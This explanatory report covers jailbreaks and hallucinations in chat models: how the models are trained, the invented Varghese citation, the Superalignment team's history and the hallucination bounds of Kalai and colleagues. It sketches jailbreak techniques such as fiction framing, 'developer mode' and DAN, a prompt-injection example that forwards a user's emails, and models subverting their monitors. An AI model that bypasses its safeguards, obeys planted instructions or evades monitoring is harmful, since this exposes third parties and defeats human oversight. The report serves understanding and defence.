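# Jailbreaks and hallucinations in deployed chat models

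## What jailbreaks and hallucinations are, and how a chat model is built

Jailbreaks and hallucinations are two kinds of failure in chat models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Both were already known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and both still occur in models from late 2026.

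A well-known hallucination comes from a New York lawsuit. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury, and in March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court. The decision does not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT for cases supporting his argument. Judge Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, found that the citation belonged to a different case from a different court, and that the invented opinion quoted other opinions that do not exist. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases.

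Jailbreaks get around a chat model's refusals. The AI Incident Database's *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022) gives an example of a refusal: at launch, ChatGPT would not explain how to hotwire a car. Users got past its refusals in less than a day. Some recast a forbidden request as fiction by asking for a story, a poem or a part in a play, and the model supplied the content it had withheld when asked directly.

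### How developers build a chat model

Pretraining comes first. A neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, processes an enormous body of text from the web and from books, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the parameters until the network predicts each next token well. The result, as Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, in *The Price of Intelligence*, explain, is a probability distribution over text, in which the probability of a passage is a product with one factor for each token given the tokens before it:

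p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The system writes by drawing a token from this distribution, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers want varied output, so the system usually doesn't pick the most probable token every time, and the same question can get different answers. The network has billions of parameters but is trained on trillions of tokens, so it stores an imperfect summary of its training text rather than a word-for-word copy.

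Hallucinations begin at this stage, because the training text isn't labeled true or false and the network learns only what fluent text looks like. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling, which follows regular patterns and which large models rarely get wrong, with birthdays, which follow no pattern. A model that has seen a person's birthday once or never has little basis for predicting it, but a specific date is still the most natural way to finish a sentence about when that person was born.

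A pretrained model makes a poor assistant because a reasonable continuation of a request may not answer it. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, gives an example from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. A user who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old.

Post-training turns the text predictor into a model that answers prompts. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the recipe that became standard. People first write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then produces pairs of answers, people pick the one they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Finally, the model answers a large set of prompts,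 the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training on people's preferences in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives figures of about 10,000 examples for the imitation step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the final step. Even so, OpenAI's human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Developers have since added more steps, more algorithms and more varied data, but they still pretrain a model first and then post-train it.

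Refusals come from post-training too. Developers give the model requests it should decline and correct it when it complies. In Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*, the computer scientist Sameer Singh says this training changes how the model expresses things but doesn't remove the information about how to build bombs. Filtering the pretraining text more strictly would be of limited help, because an ordinary chemistry textbook contains enough to explain how to poison someone.

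The material that a jailbreak brings out comes from pretraining, but a jailbreak is possible only once post-training has taught the model to refuse. It works by finding an input that the refusal training did not cover. Hallucinations can occur without any post-training. Post-training could in principle reduce them by teaching the model to abstain, that is, to reply "I don't know" instead of answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Vempala, 2025) argues that it often does the opposite, because graders mark an abstention as harshly as an error and the model therefore loses nothing by guessing.

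Users interact with a product built around the model. The developer places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the conversation. A search tool may fetch documents and add them to the text the model reads. Safety classifiers, which are separate automated checks, scan prompts, replies or the model's internal signals and block what they classify as harmful. The safeguards Anthropic lists for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, include classifiers, safety training, access controls and offline monitoring, which searches past conversations for patterns of misuse. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

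*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) distinguishes safeguards that change the model during training from those that flag or filter its inputs and outputs afterwards. A filter may still block a prompt that defeats the trained refusal. Evaluating a claim that someone has "jailbroken" a product therefore requires checking which layers the prompt got past.

### What counts as a jailbreak

A model can be jailbroken only if it has a safeguard to get around. Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. If a partner gets an answer from Mythos 5 that only Fable 5 would block, that isn't a jailbreak. Nor is it a jailbreak to get an answer from a model that anyone can download with its refusals already removed. Blue41, a security group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, argues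 that attackers prefer the easiest route, which may be one of these downloadable models or a commercial model that they have fine-tuned (trained a little further) until it stops refusing. If so, the danger of a given jailbreak depends partly on what an attacker could get without one.

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it was only supposed to read. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who coined the term prompt injection, complained about this confusion. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on a model's safety filters, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines a developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a document, and a line planted in the document tells the assistant to forward the user's private emails. Forwarding email is an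 acceptable task, but the instruction came from whoever planted the line, not from the user. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

Blue41 prefers to treat jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as one route to it. This is partly right, since a planted instruction could itself contain a jailbreak. But the email example involves no forbidden content, so a defence that looked only for such content would miss it.

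Jailbreaks also vary greatly in how much they unblock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates narrow jailbreaks, which unblock a single specific behaviour, from universal ones, where one technique unblocks a whole class of forbidden tasks. Minor jailbreaks unblock less than either. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within that margin. Breadth matters because a serious attack usually takes several steps, and a technique that works on only one step leaves the attacker to do the others without it. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, "universal" describes a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, but such a method need not work on requests about other subjects, such as biological weapons.

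People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Science News describes users getting Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its private instructions alongside the early ChatGPT jailbreaks, while Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not try to stop people extracting them. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* attributes public disputes to differing definitions. It says vendors reserve the word for a complete and reliable bypass of every filter, while researchers use it for any method that yields restricted output. That seems overstated in Anthropic's case, because the company's published definition covers any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards and it uses a severity scale to rate importance. The two sides disagree instead about how much a narrow jailbreak matters.

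### What counts as a hallucination

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, asked a widely used chatbot for the title of his doctoral dissertation three times and got three different wrong answers. The same happened when he asked for his birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares such replies to a student's guesses in a hard exam. The errors are hard to notice largely because they are specific and fluent. An article by Russinovich and colleagues includes a labelled example, a reference that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up.

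Some writers define hallucination more broadly. Russinovich and colleagues, for example, include self-contradictions and summaries that leave out an important fact. A narrower definition is more useful for working out causes, and it excludes several related failures.

A model lies when it asserts something that it internally represents as false, whereas a hallucinating model may have no representation of the truth either way. Schwartz eventually said that ChatGPT had responded "without regard for the truth of the answers it was providing". Castel did not believe his account of when he had realised this, but the description fits a typical hallucination well. ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* existed would have read the same whether or not the model internally represented the case as invented, so telling a lie from a hallucination requires evidence about the model's internals.

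Outdated knowledge is also distinct from hallucination. A model whose training data end in 2023 may name an official who left office in 2024 as the current officeholder. The claim was once true and the training text supported it. A newer model or a search tool would correct it. Russinovich and colleagues nevertheless list the training cutoff among the causes of hallucination, so it is worth checking what a published hallucination rate includes.

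A reasoning error starts from correct information. For example, a model may read two train times accurately and then subtract them wrongly. In practice, the line between reasoning errors and hallucinations is blurred, because a model writes one token at a time and builds on what it has already written. If its answer to "Is the sky blue?" happens to begin with "No", it may go on to invent an explanation of why the sky is some other colour.

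A hallucination can be an error about the world, such as a wrong date for Kalai's birthday, or an error about a supplied document, where the model contradicts or goes beyond a text the user gave it. A statement can be true of the world and still be unsupported by the document. For example, a summary of a medical report might add a correct dose that the report never mentions. Search tools make this distinction more important than it was in 2022. Giving the model relevant pages helps with facts that its parameters do not hold, but it then has to report those pages accurately, and a user who sees a link beside a sentence may not check that the page supports it.

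### Who sets each failure off

Unlike a jailbreak, which requires someone trying to cause it, a hallucination can reach a user who did nothing unusual. Schwartz asked for case law and then for more cases, and Castel observed that the chatbot "complied by making them up". Schwartz did ask only for decisions that supported his side, but lawyers routinely do that.

A person who jailbreaks a model wants the output and will usually reword the request and try again after a refusal. An average over ordinary conversations therefore reveals little about how well the safeguards hold, though it is close to the right measure for hallucinations. A hallucination misleads the person who asked, while a jailbreak mainly threatens third parties. Jailbreaks affect ordinary users indirectly, because safeguards also block some harmless requests, which are called false positives. Anthropic accepted more false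 positives with Fable 5 in order to miss fewer dangerous requests.

Both failures can also occur in one reply, because a jailbroken model may give incorrect instructions. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak therefore scores lower if only an expert could tell its working outputs from the useless ones.

### From November 2022 to November 2026

OpenAI had seen both problems before it released ChatGPT. In January 2022, it made a model trained with RLHF the default for its customers. Jan Leike, a researcher at OpenAI, told Kahn at the time that the model would still sometimes ignore an instruction or produce something toxic, and Kahn noted that it could still generate false information. When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, it warned that the safety features would sometimes allow harmful content and sometimes block harmless content.

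The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gathered the first day's results in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. Besides using fiction, poetry and acting, users had told the model that it was helping to improve its own filters, or had asked for examples of how an AI should not respond. Some attempts failed, including one by a user who asked for forbidden details to make a novel accurate, and OpenAI already seemed to be adding safeguards. Mowshowitz concluded that if a system has a capability, someone will find a way to use it, and that no amount of tuning the output will remove the capability. In the months that followed, users told ChatGPT that it was in "developer mode", or asked it to play a chatbot called DAN, short for "do anything now". Users found other tricks as developers blocked the ones they learned of.

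Mowshowitz's conclusion has held up in part. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any developer at present. But jailbreaking now takes much more effort. In 2022 amateurs could do it in an afternoon, whereas testers inside and outside Anthropic spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak.

Hallucinations have become less frequent but have not gone away. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than its earlier models but still did so. Invented cases still reach the courts. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for several kinds of misconduct, including dishonesty about four decisions that an AI system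 had made up. When a federal court told her to produce the decisions, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that contained none of them.

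## How the laboratories separated this work from superintelligence alignment

In 2022 one team at OpenAI worked on preventing models from making things up or complying with harmful requests, and on the future problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI called all of this alignment, meaning the effort to make an AI system do what people intend. In July 2023 it set up a separate team for superintelligence alignment, the research on those future systems, while other teams continued to work on ChatGPT's failures.

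### One alignment team in 2022

InstructGPT, the RLHF-trained model that OpenAI made its default in January 2022, was a project of the Alignment team, led by Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike. Lowe, Leike and their colleagues wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty included not fabricating information, so *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reported hallucination as one measure of alignment. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, InstructGPT hallucinated 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Kahn's report on the release also listed GPT-3's tendency to make things up among OpenAI's alignment problems, along with its racist text and its failure to follow instructions.

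Refusal was a newer concern. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Lowe and Leike warned that a model trained to follow instructions might also follow harmful ones more readily. It would have to learn to refuse some of them, and they called doing this reliably "an important open research problem". Meanwhile, OpenAI reviewed customers' applications before they went live, filtered content and monitored for misuse. InstructGPT was the first product to which the company had applied its alignment research, so the team had not been responsible for a deployed model before.

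By August 2022 the team was describing both failures as gaps in alignment. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that InstructGPT was far from fully aligned, partly because it was not always truthful and did not reliably refuse harmful tasks. Some of their research preparing for models whose work people could not easily check also dealt with factual errors. For example, they had trained a model to browse the web and supply quotes and links so that a person could judge whether an answer was accurate.

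The same post contains an early argument for treating the future problem separately. OpenAI expected that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would involve "very different problems" from aligning then-current models. It thought the transition to AGI would probably be gradual, but if it was abrupt, most of the lessons from InstructGPT might be of little direct use. OpenAI also admitted that it was investing too little in robustness, the study of how systems hold up under unusual or hostile inputs, which covers jailbreaks.

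### The practical and scalable halves

In July 2023 Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the team had two halves in 2022. "Practical alignment" aligned OpenAI's most capable models, mainly GPT-4, while "scalable alignment" studied problems that did not exist yet.

This arrangement changed when ChatGPT became a large product. Improving RLHF and making the model pleasant to use took a lot of work, which Leike said had never belonged on the alignment team. Many other teams took over the practical work, which he estimated involved "probably more than a hundred people or even hundreds". The scalable half became the core of the new Superalignment team.

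The credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, show the division partly in place four months before OpenAI announced Superalignment. Leike and Lowe were the alignment co-leads, while Johannes Heidecke and Chong Zhang were co-leads for "refusals & model safety". But the same people did much of the work. Leike and Lowe are also among the fourteen contributors to refusals, and all four co-leads belonged to a larger group, "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment", under Schulman. The credits show contributions to one model, not reporting lines, but they fit Leike's account of a practical half that was already merging into product work.

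Leike also gave Filan a technical reason for studying future systems separately. RLHF works only if a person can tell which of two answers is better. People can usually do this for ChatGPT, but if an AI system did the equivalent of millions of researchers' work, nobody could read all of it and reviewers would miss important errors. Improving RLHF for ChatGPT would not solve this problem.

The two kinds of work also face different commercial pressures. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for any capability a model loses when developers align it. Leike said that a chatbot with a high alignment tax loses customers to its competitors, but an AI system that OpenAI uses internally for alignment research only has to be useful to OpenAI. A method that reduces capability too much for ChatGPT could therefore still be worth developing for alignment research.

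### The Superalignment announcement

OpenAI announced the team in *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. Leike would lead it with Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. They aimed to solve the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment within four years, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it at large scale to work out how to align more capable systems. The team would train it using scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems' work. They would check it with automated tools that search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. They would then deliberately train misaligned models to see whether these checks caught them.

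OpenAI's announcement described its superintelligence alignment work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. It also listed other risks that OpenAI was working on separately, including misuse and overreliance. Jailbreaks fall under misuse. Overreliance, which means trusting a model more than it deserves, makes hallucinations harmful, but the announcement does not mention hallucinations.

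Leike was more specific about jailbreaks two weeks later, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. When Wiblin asked what would happen to OpenAI's existing safety work, Leike said that a lot of important work remained to keep current systems safe and prevent their misuse, including "fixing jailbreaking" and finding ways to monitor automatically for abuse. He said this work had to continue and that it happened "in the context of the ChatGPT product".

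He still thought jailbreaks were relevant to superintelligence. Earlier in the interview, he had said that one of the new team's research questions was how to make a model robust enough that nobody could jailbreak it and it could not subvert the systems monitoring it. The product teams were responsible for fixing the jailbreaks that users found, while Superalignment could study the underlying weakness.

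Leike also wanted the teams to stay in contact. He told Filan that one advantage of working at OpenAI was being able to find out whether the research was useful, and that if the Superalignment team was doing its job well, its methods should help align GPT-5.

### Who worked on hallucinations

It is harder to say who became responsible for hallucinations. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists separate leads for refusals, long inputs, computer code and the format of chat messages, but none for hallucination or factual accuracy. It discusses hallucinations as a limitation of the model and refusals in a later section, "Risks & mitigations".

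Some of the credited work was related to hallucination. Pamela Mishkin led evaluations of economic impact and overreliance, and was one of three people who analysed overreliance. Stephanie Lin, the first author of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, worked on refusals and model safety. Someone had also built OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, which covered nine categories of question and on which GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model. The lack of a named lead probably means that the work was spread across post-training, rather than that nobody was doing it, since the report attributes GPT-4's large gain on TruthfulQA to RLHF.

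Evidence from 2025 also suggests that post-training researchers handled this work. TBPN Digest's *Max Schwarzer on GPT-5's post-training breakthrough* (2025) summarises an interview with Schwarzer, who led much of the research for GPT-5. An early version of the model had not improved enough to meet OpenAI's internal standard, so the researchers spent several months rebuilding the whole post-training process. Schwarzer traced both hallucinations and safety failures to a faulty reward function, the rule that scores a model's answers during training. The summary is second-hand and therefore weak evidence of who did what, but it suggests the same rebuild addressed both problems.

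By then, OpenAI's public descriptions of hallucinations had also changed. In 2022 it presented fewer made-up facts as progress on alignment. *Introducing GPT-5* puts the reduction in hallucinations under a heading about a "more robust, reliable, and helpful model". When OpenAI explained the causes of hallucination a month later, it began with its efforts to make AI systems "more useful and reliable". Launch announcements are written for customers, so this wording may reflect marketing more than how teams were organized. Still, although work on both jailbreaks and hallucinations had left the alignment team, OpenAI treated jailbreaks as a matter of safety and misuse, and hallucinations mainly as a matter of product quality.

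### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months. Sutskever left the company in May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Leike had estimated that at least four times as many people worked on the practical side, although he was counting everyone involved across many teams.

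In a series of public posts, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came out of OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and when it asked for more between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

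The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI's staff forced Altman's return. Sutskever then stopped working at the company, and the team lost its only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the problems had been there from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

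Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise was. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. Leike had told Wiblin that the 20% was of all the compute OpenAI had or had ordered, and was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". On that reading, giving Superalignment a small share in its first ten months would not have broken a four-year commitment. Refusing the team's requests for more would not have either, if OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in later years.

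Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike publicly, thanking him and saying that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future models safe. If so, OpenAI was moving away from the separate team's purpose of working on problems that current models did not yet have.

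OpenAI's compute pledge, originally for superintelligence alignment, also changed. TIME's *Jan Leike* reports that in August 2024 Altman committed at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". On its face, this wording would also cover compute spent on testing ChatGPT's refusals, so OpenAI could meet the commitment without doing any research on superintelligence.

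### OpenAI after Superalignment

OpenAI's job advertisements place its practical safety work in a team called Safety Systems. *Software Engineer, AI Safety* says the team builds on "many years of our practical alignment work", and seeks an engineer motivated by "present-day" AI safety to build systems that detect abuse and moderate content. *Program Manager, Safety* lists the team's work as evaluations, safeguards, red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a model's safeguards) and deployment decisions. This work clearly includes jailbreaks. The software engineer's listed duties do not mention false answers, although the team's general mission includes making models reliable.

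Safety Systems also does some of Superalignment's former work. OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety Oversight* describes a research group that works on both robustness and scalable oversight and applies the results to deployed models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* describes Preparedness, a team within Safety Systems that deals with extreme risks. Its work includes keeping safeguards against both misuse and misalignment adequate as models become more capable. The job in OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations* involves working with the pretraining and post-training teams to build safety measures into large training runs.

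These job advertisements suggest that OpenAI no longer divides the work as it did in 2023, and that one department now covers both the misuse of current models and some of the research on overseeing more capable ones. However, the advertisements are undated, and they describe only what the company wants a team to do, not how many people it has, how much compute it gets or whether its methods work.

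OpenAI still supports research under the name "alignment". In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that the UK AI Security Institute created. It argued that companies like itself are in a unique position to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of compute. But as the dispute over the Superalignment team's compute showed, a company's safety team may not be able to use those resources.

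The structure changed again in July 2026. Heidecke, the head of safety and a former co-lead for refusals on GPT-4, told staff that he was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-presidential role. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reports that an executive in charge of both would replace him. Sina's *OpenAI安全系统负责人据悉将离职* (2026) cites a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced that the safety team would come under a vice president of research.

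Accounts differ on whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team. In August, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had broken up the team in July during the restructuring. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI kept the team's name but moved some of its staff or duties, but that is a guess.

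The merger put safety staff closer to the people who train the models. That could help with both jailbreaks and hallucinations, since post-training affects both. It could also make safety staff less independent when a safeguard would delay a release or make a product less useful.

### Anthropic

Leike told Filan in 2023 that Anthropic and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, were to some extent also trying to solve superintelligence alignment, the problem his team at OpenAI was working on. He later left OpenAI for Anthropic. TIME reported that he helped lead alignment work there and continued to study scalable oversight.

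Anthropic also divides the two kinds of work between separate teams, Safeguards and Alignment Science. But the number of people working on jailbreaks can change quickly when a launch requires it. In the month before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic moved staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It wanted to offer Fable 5 to the public even though the underlying model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

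The transfer is better evidence of effort than a job advertisement, because Anthropic described people who had moved. But Anthropic did not give the group's original size, and doubling a group of ten is a much smaller commitment than doubling a group of a hundred. It also did not say which teams the staff came from. If some came from Alignment Science, the launch may have slowed research on future systems. If they came from product teams, it may not have affected that research.

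After a reported jailbreak led to the suspension of Fable 5 that June, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. It also promised dedicated teams for joint security research with the US government, and compute for the government's own testing. Watching for reports of jailbreaks in a released model is very different from the work Leike described in 2023, which was preparing for problems that no model yet had.

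## Why models hallucinate, from statistical theory and model internals

In a preprint that OpenAI released in September 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang traced hallucinations to two causes. Pretraining produces them even if the training text contains no errors, and the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing over declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument and added an experiment on grading in a *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

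### Writing a valid statement and recognising one

The argument about pretraining compares writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model that would do badly at judging validity must also write errors. This helps because statisticians have studied yes-or-no classification for decades and understand what makes it hard.

The result needs some notation:

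- X is the set of plausible texts. It divides into the valid texts, V, and the errors, E. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- p is the probability distribution that the training text comes from. The proof assumes that p(E) = 0, meaning the training text contains no errors.
- p̂ is the distribution that the model has learned, and err = p̂(E) is the probability that a text it writes is an error.

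The yes-or-no test, which they call Is-It-Valid, is half valid texts drawn from p and half errors picked at random from E. Nobody trains the model to take this test, but its probabilities supply an answer: "yes" if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and "no" otherwise. The share of wrong answers is err_iiv. The theorem is then:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts that get a "yes". It is zero when the model and the training distribution give T the same total probability.

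Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so each is classified as "no". That is correct for all the errors and wrong for the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date gets a "yes", so δ is 0. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%. If the model had memorised the date, err_iiv would be 0 and the bound would be negative, so it would not constrain the error rate.

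The factor of 2 comes from comparing how much each misjudged text adds to the two error rates. An error that gets a "yes" adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, because it is one of |E| equally likely texts in half of the test. Its probability must be above 1/|E| to get a "yes", so it adds at least twice as much to err. The other possible mistake is a valid text that gets a "no". If the training distribution puts a lot of probability on such texts, a model with a small δ must also put about that much probability below the threshold. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability, since there are |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each, and the rest falls on errors.

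The theorem holds for any model, but it is informative only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small because it minimises cross-entropy, a penalty for giving low probability to text that actually occurs. If δ were above zero, scaling the probabilities of all the "yes" texts up or down by one common factor would reduce the penalty, so training could still easily improve the model. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, which seems safe for a network with billions of parameters.

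A small δ is a weak form of calibration, but it concerns the probabilities a model gives to texts, not the confidence it expresses in words. In the birthday example, giving each date a probability of 1/365 accurately reflects how little the training text revealed. But when the model writes an answer, it samples one of those dates and states it with no more hedging than it would use for Einstein's birthday.

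Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for models that respond to prompts. It replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. It assumes that the training text consists of valid dialogues whose prompts resemble the ones users will send. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it doesn't hold.

Besides lacking the relevant facts, a model might fail the yes-or-no test because it represents the question badly. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. A better model can avoid this kind of error, but no model can work out a birthday that follows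 no pattern and appears nowhere in its training text.

### Facts that appear once

Turning this into a hallucination rate requires knowing how many of the facts people ask about are missing from the training text. Nobody can count them directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate such quantities, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The probability that the next observation will be something new is close to the share of past observations that were of things seen exactly once. If a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings and 20 were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%.

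Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts. A prompt is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once among the N training examples, ignoring any examples where the response was an abstention. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E_c is the set of wrong answers to prompt c, so for birthdays min|E_c| is 364. The 2 comes from the two valid responses to each prompt, the right answer and "I don't know".

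In the paper's example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training set. A calibrated base model (one that has only been through pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The smaller terms subtract little from this bound if the training set is large. With a billion birthday statements and δ = 0, the second and third terms subtract about half a percentage point each, which leaves a bound of 18.9%. With a million statements, the third term alone subtracts nearly 12 points, and the bound falls below 8%.

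The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If 1,000 statements mention 200 people once each and 100 people eight times each, the singleton rate is 20%, although two-thirds of the people are singletons. The error rate is also weighted by mentions, because the theorem assumes that users ask about each person about as often as the training text mentions them. If users ask about obscure people more often than that, a model could do worse.

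The singletons indicate how many people's birthdays the model never saw, and the model need not get the singletons themselves wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a learning method that memorises every birthday it sees, including the singletons, and picks a random date for everyone else. All its errors are therefore about people whose birthdays it never saw. The method is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so the lower bound is about as high as it could be.

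The proof depends on the facts being arbitrary, meaning that each right answer is random and independent of the others. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains that a model's output cannot depend on an answer missing from its training data, so the missing birthdays can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. No method can guess answers drawn that way better than chance. The proof would not hold for facts that a model could partly infer, such as the native language of someone whose home town it has stored.

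Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because the theorem already covers text that includes them. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as its training text does, and the rest of the time it still fills in a date.

This explanation does not cover some of the best-known hallucinations. A book or article usually appears in many places, including catalogues, CVs and other works' references, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is poor representation, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Poor representation may also explain the court decisions that ChatGPT invented for Steven Schwartz, since later opinions and legal databases repeat the names of real cases.

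#### The older theorem and an experimental test

The singleton bound extends an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their example of an arbitrary fact was that a certain person had eaten a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A system that suggests the next word on a phone should consider "sandwich" likely after "tuna". But if the same system writes such sentences by itself, nearly all of them will be false. With a probability of at least 99%, their simplest bound is:

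hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

MF, the monofact rate, is the share of the n training documents whose fact appears only once. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, after grouping statements that the model gives similar probabilities. If half of all posts about people's lunches contain a fact found nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it writes about.

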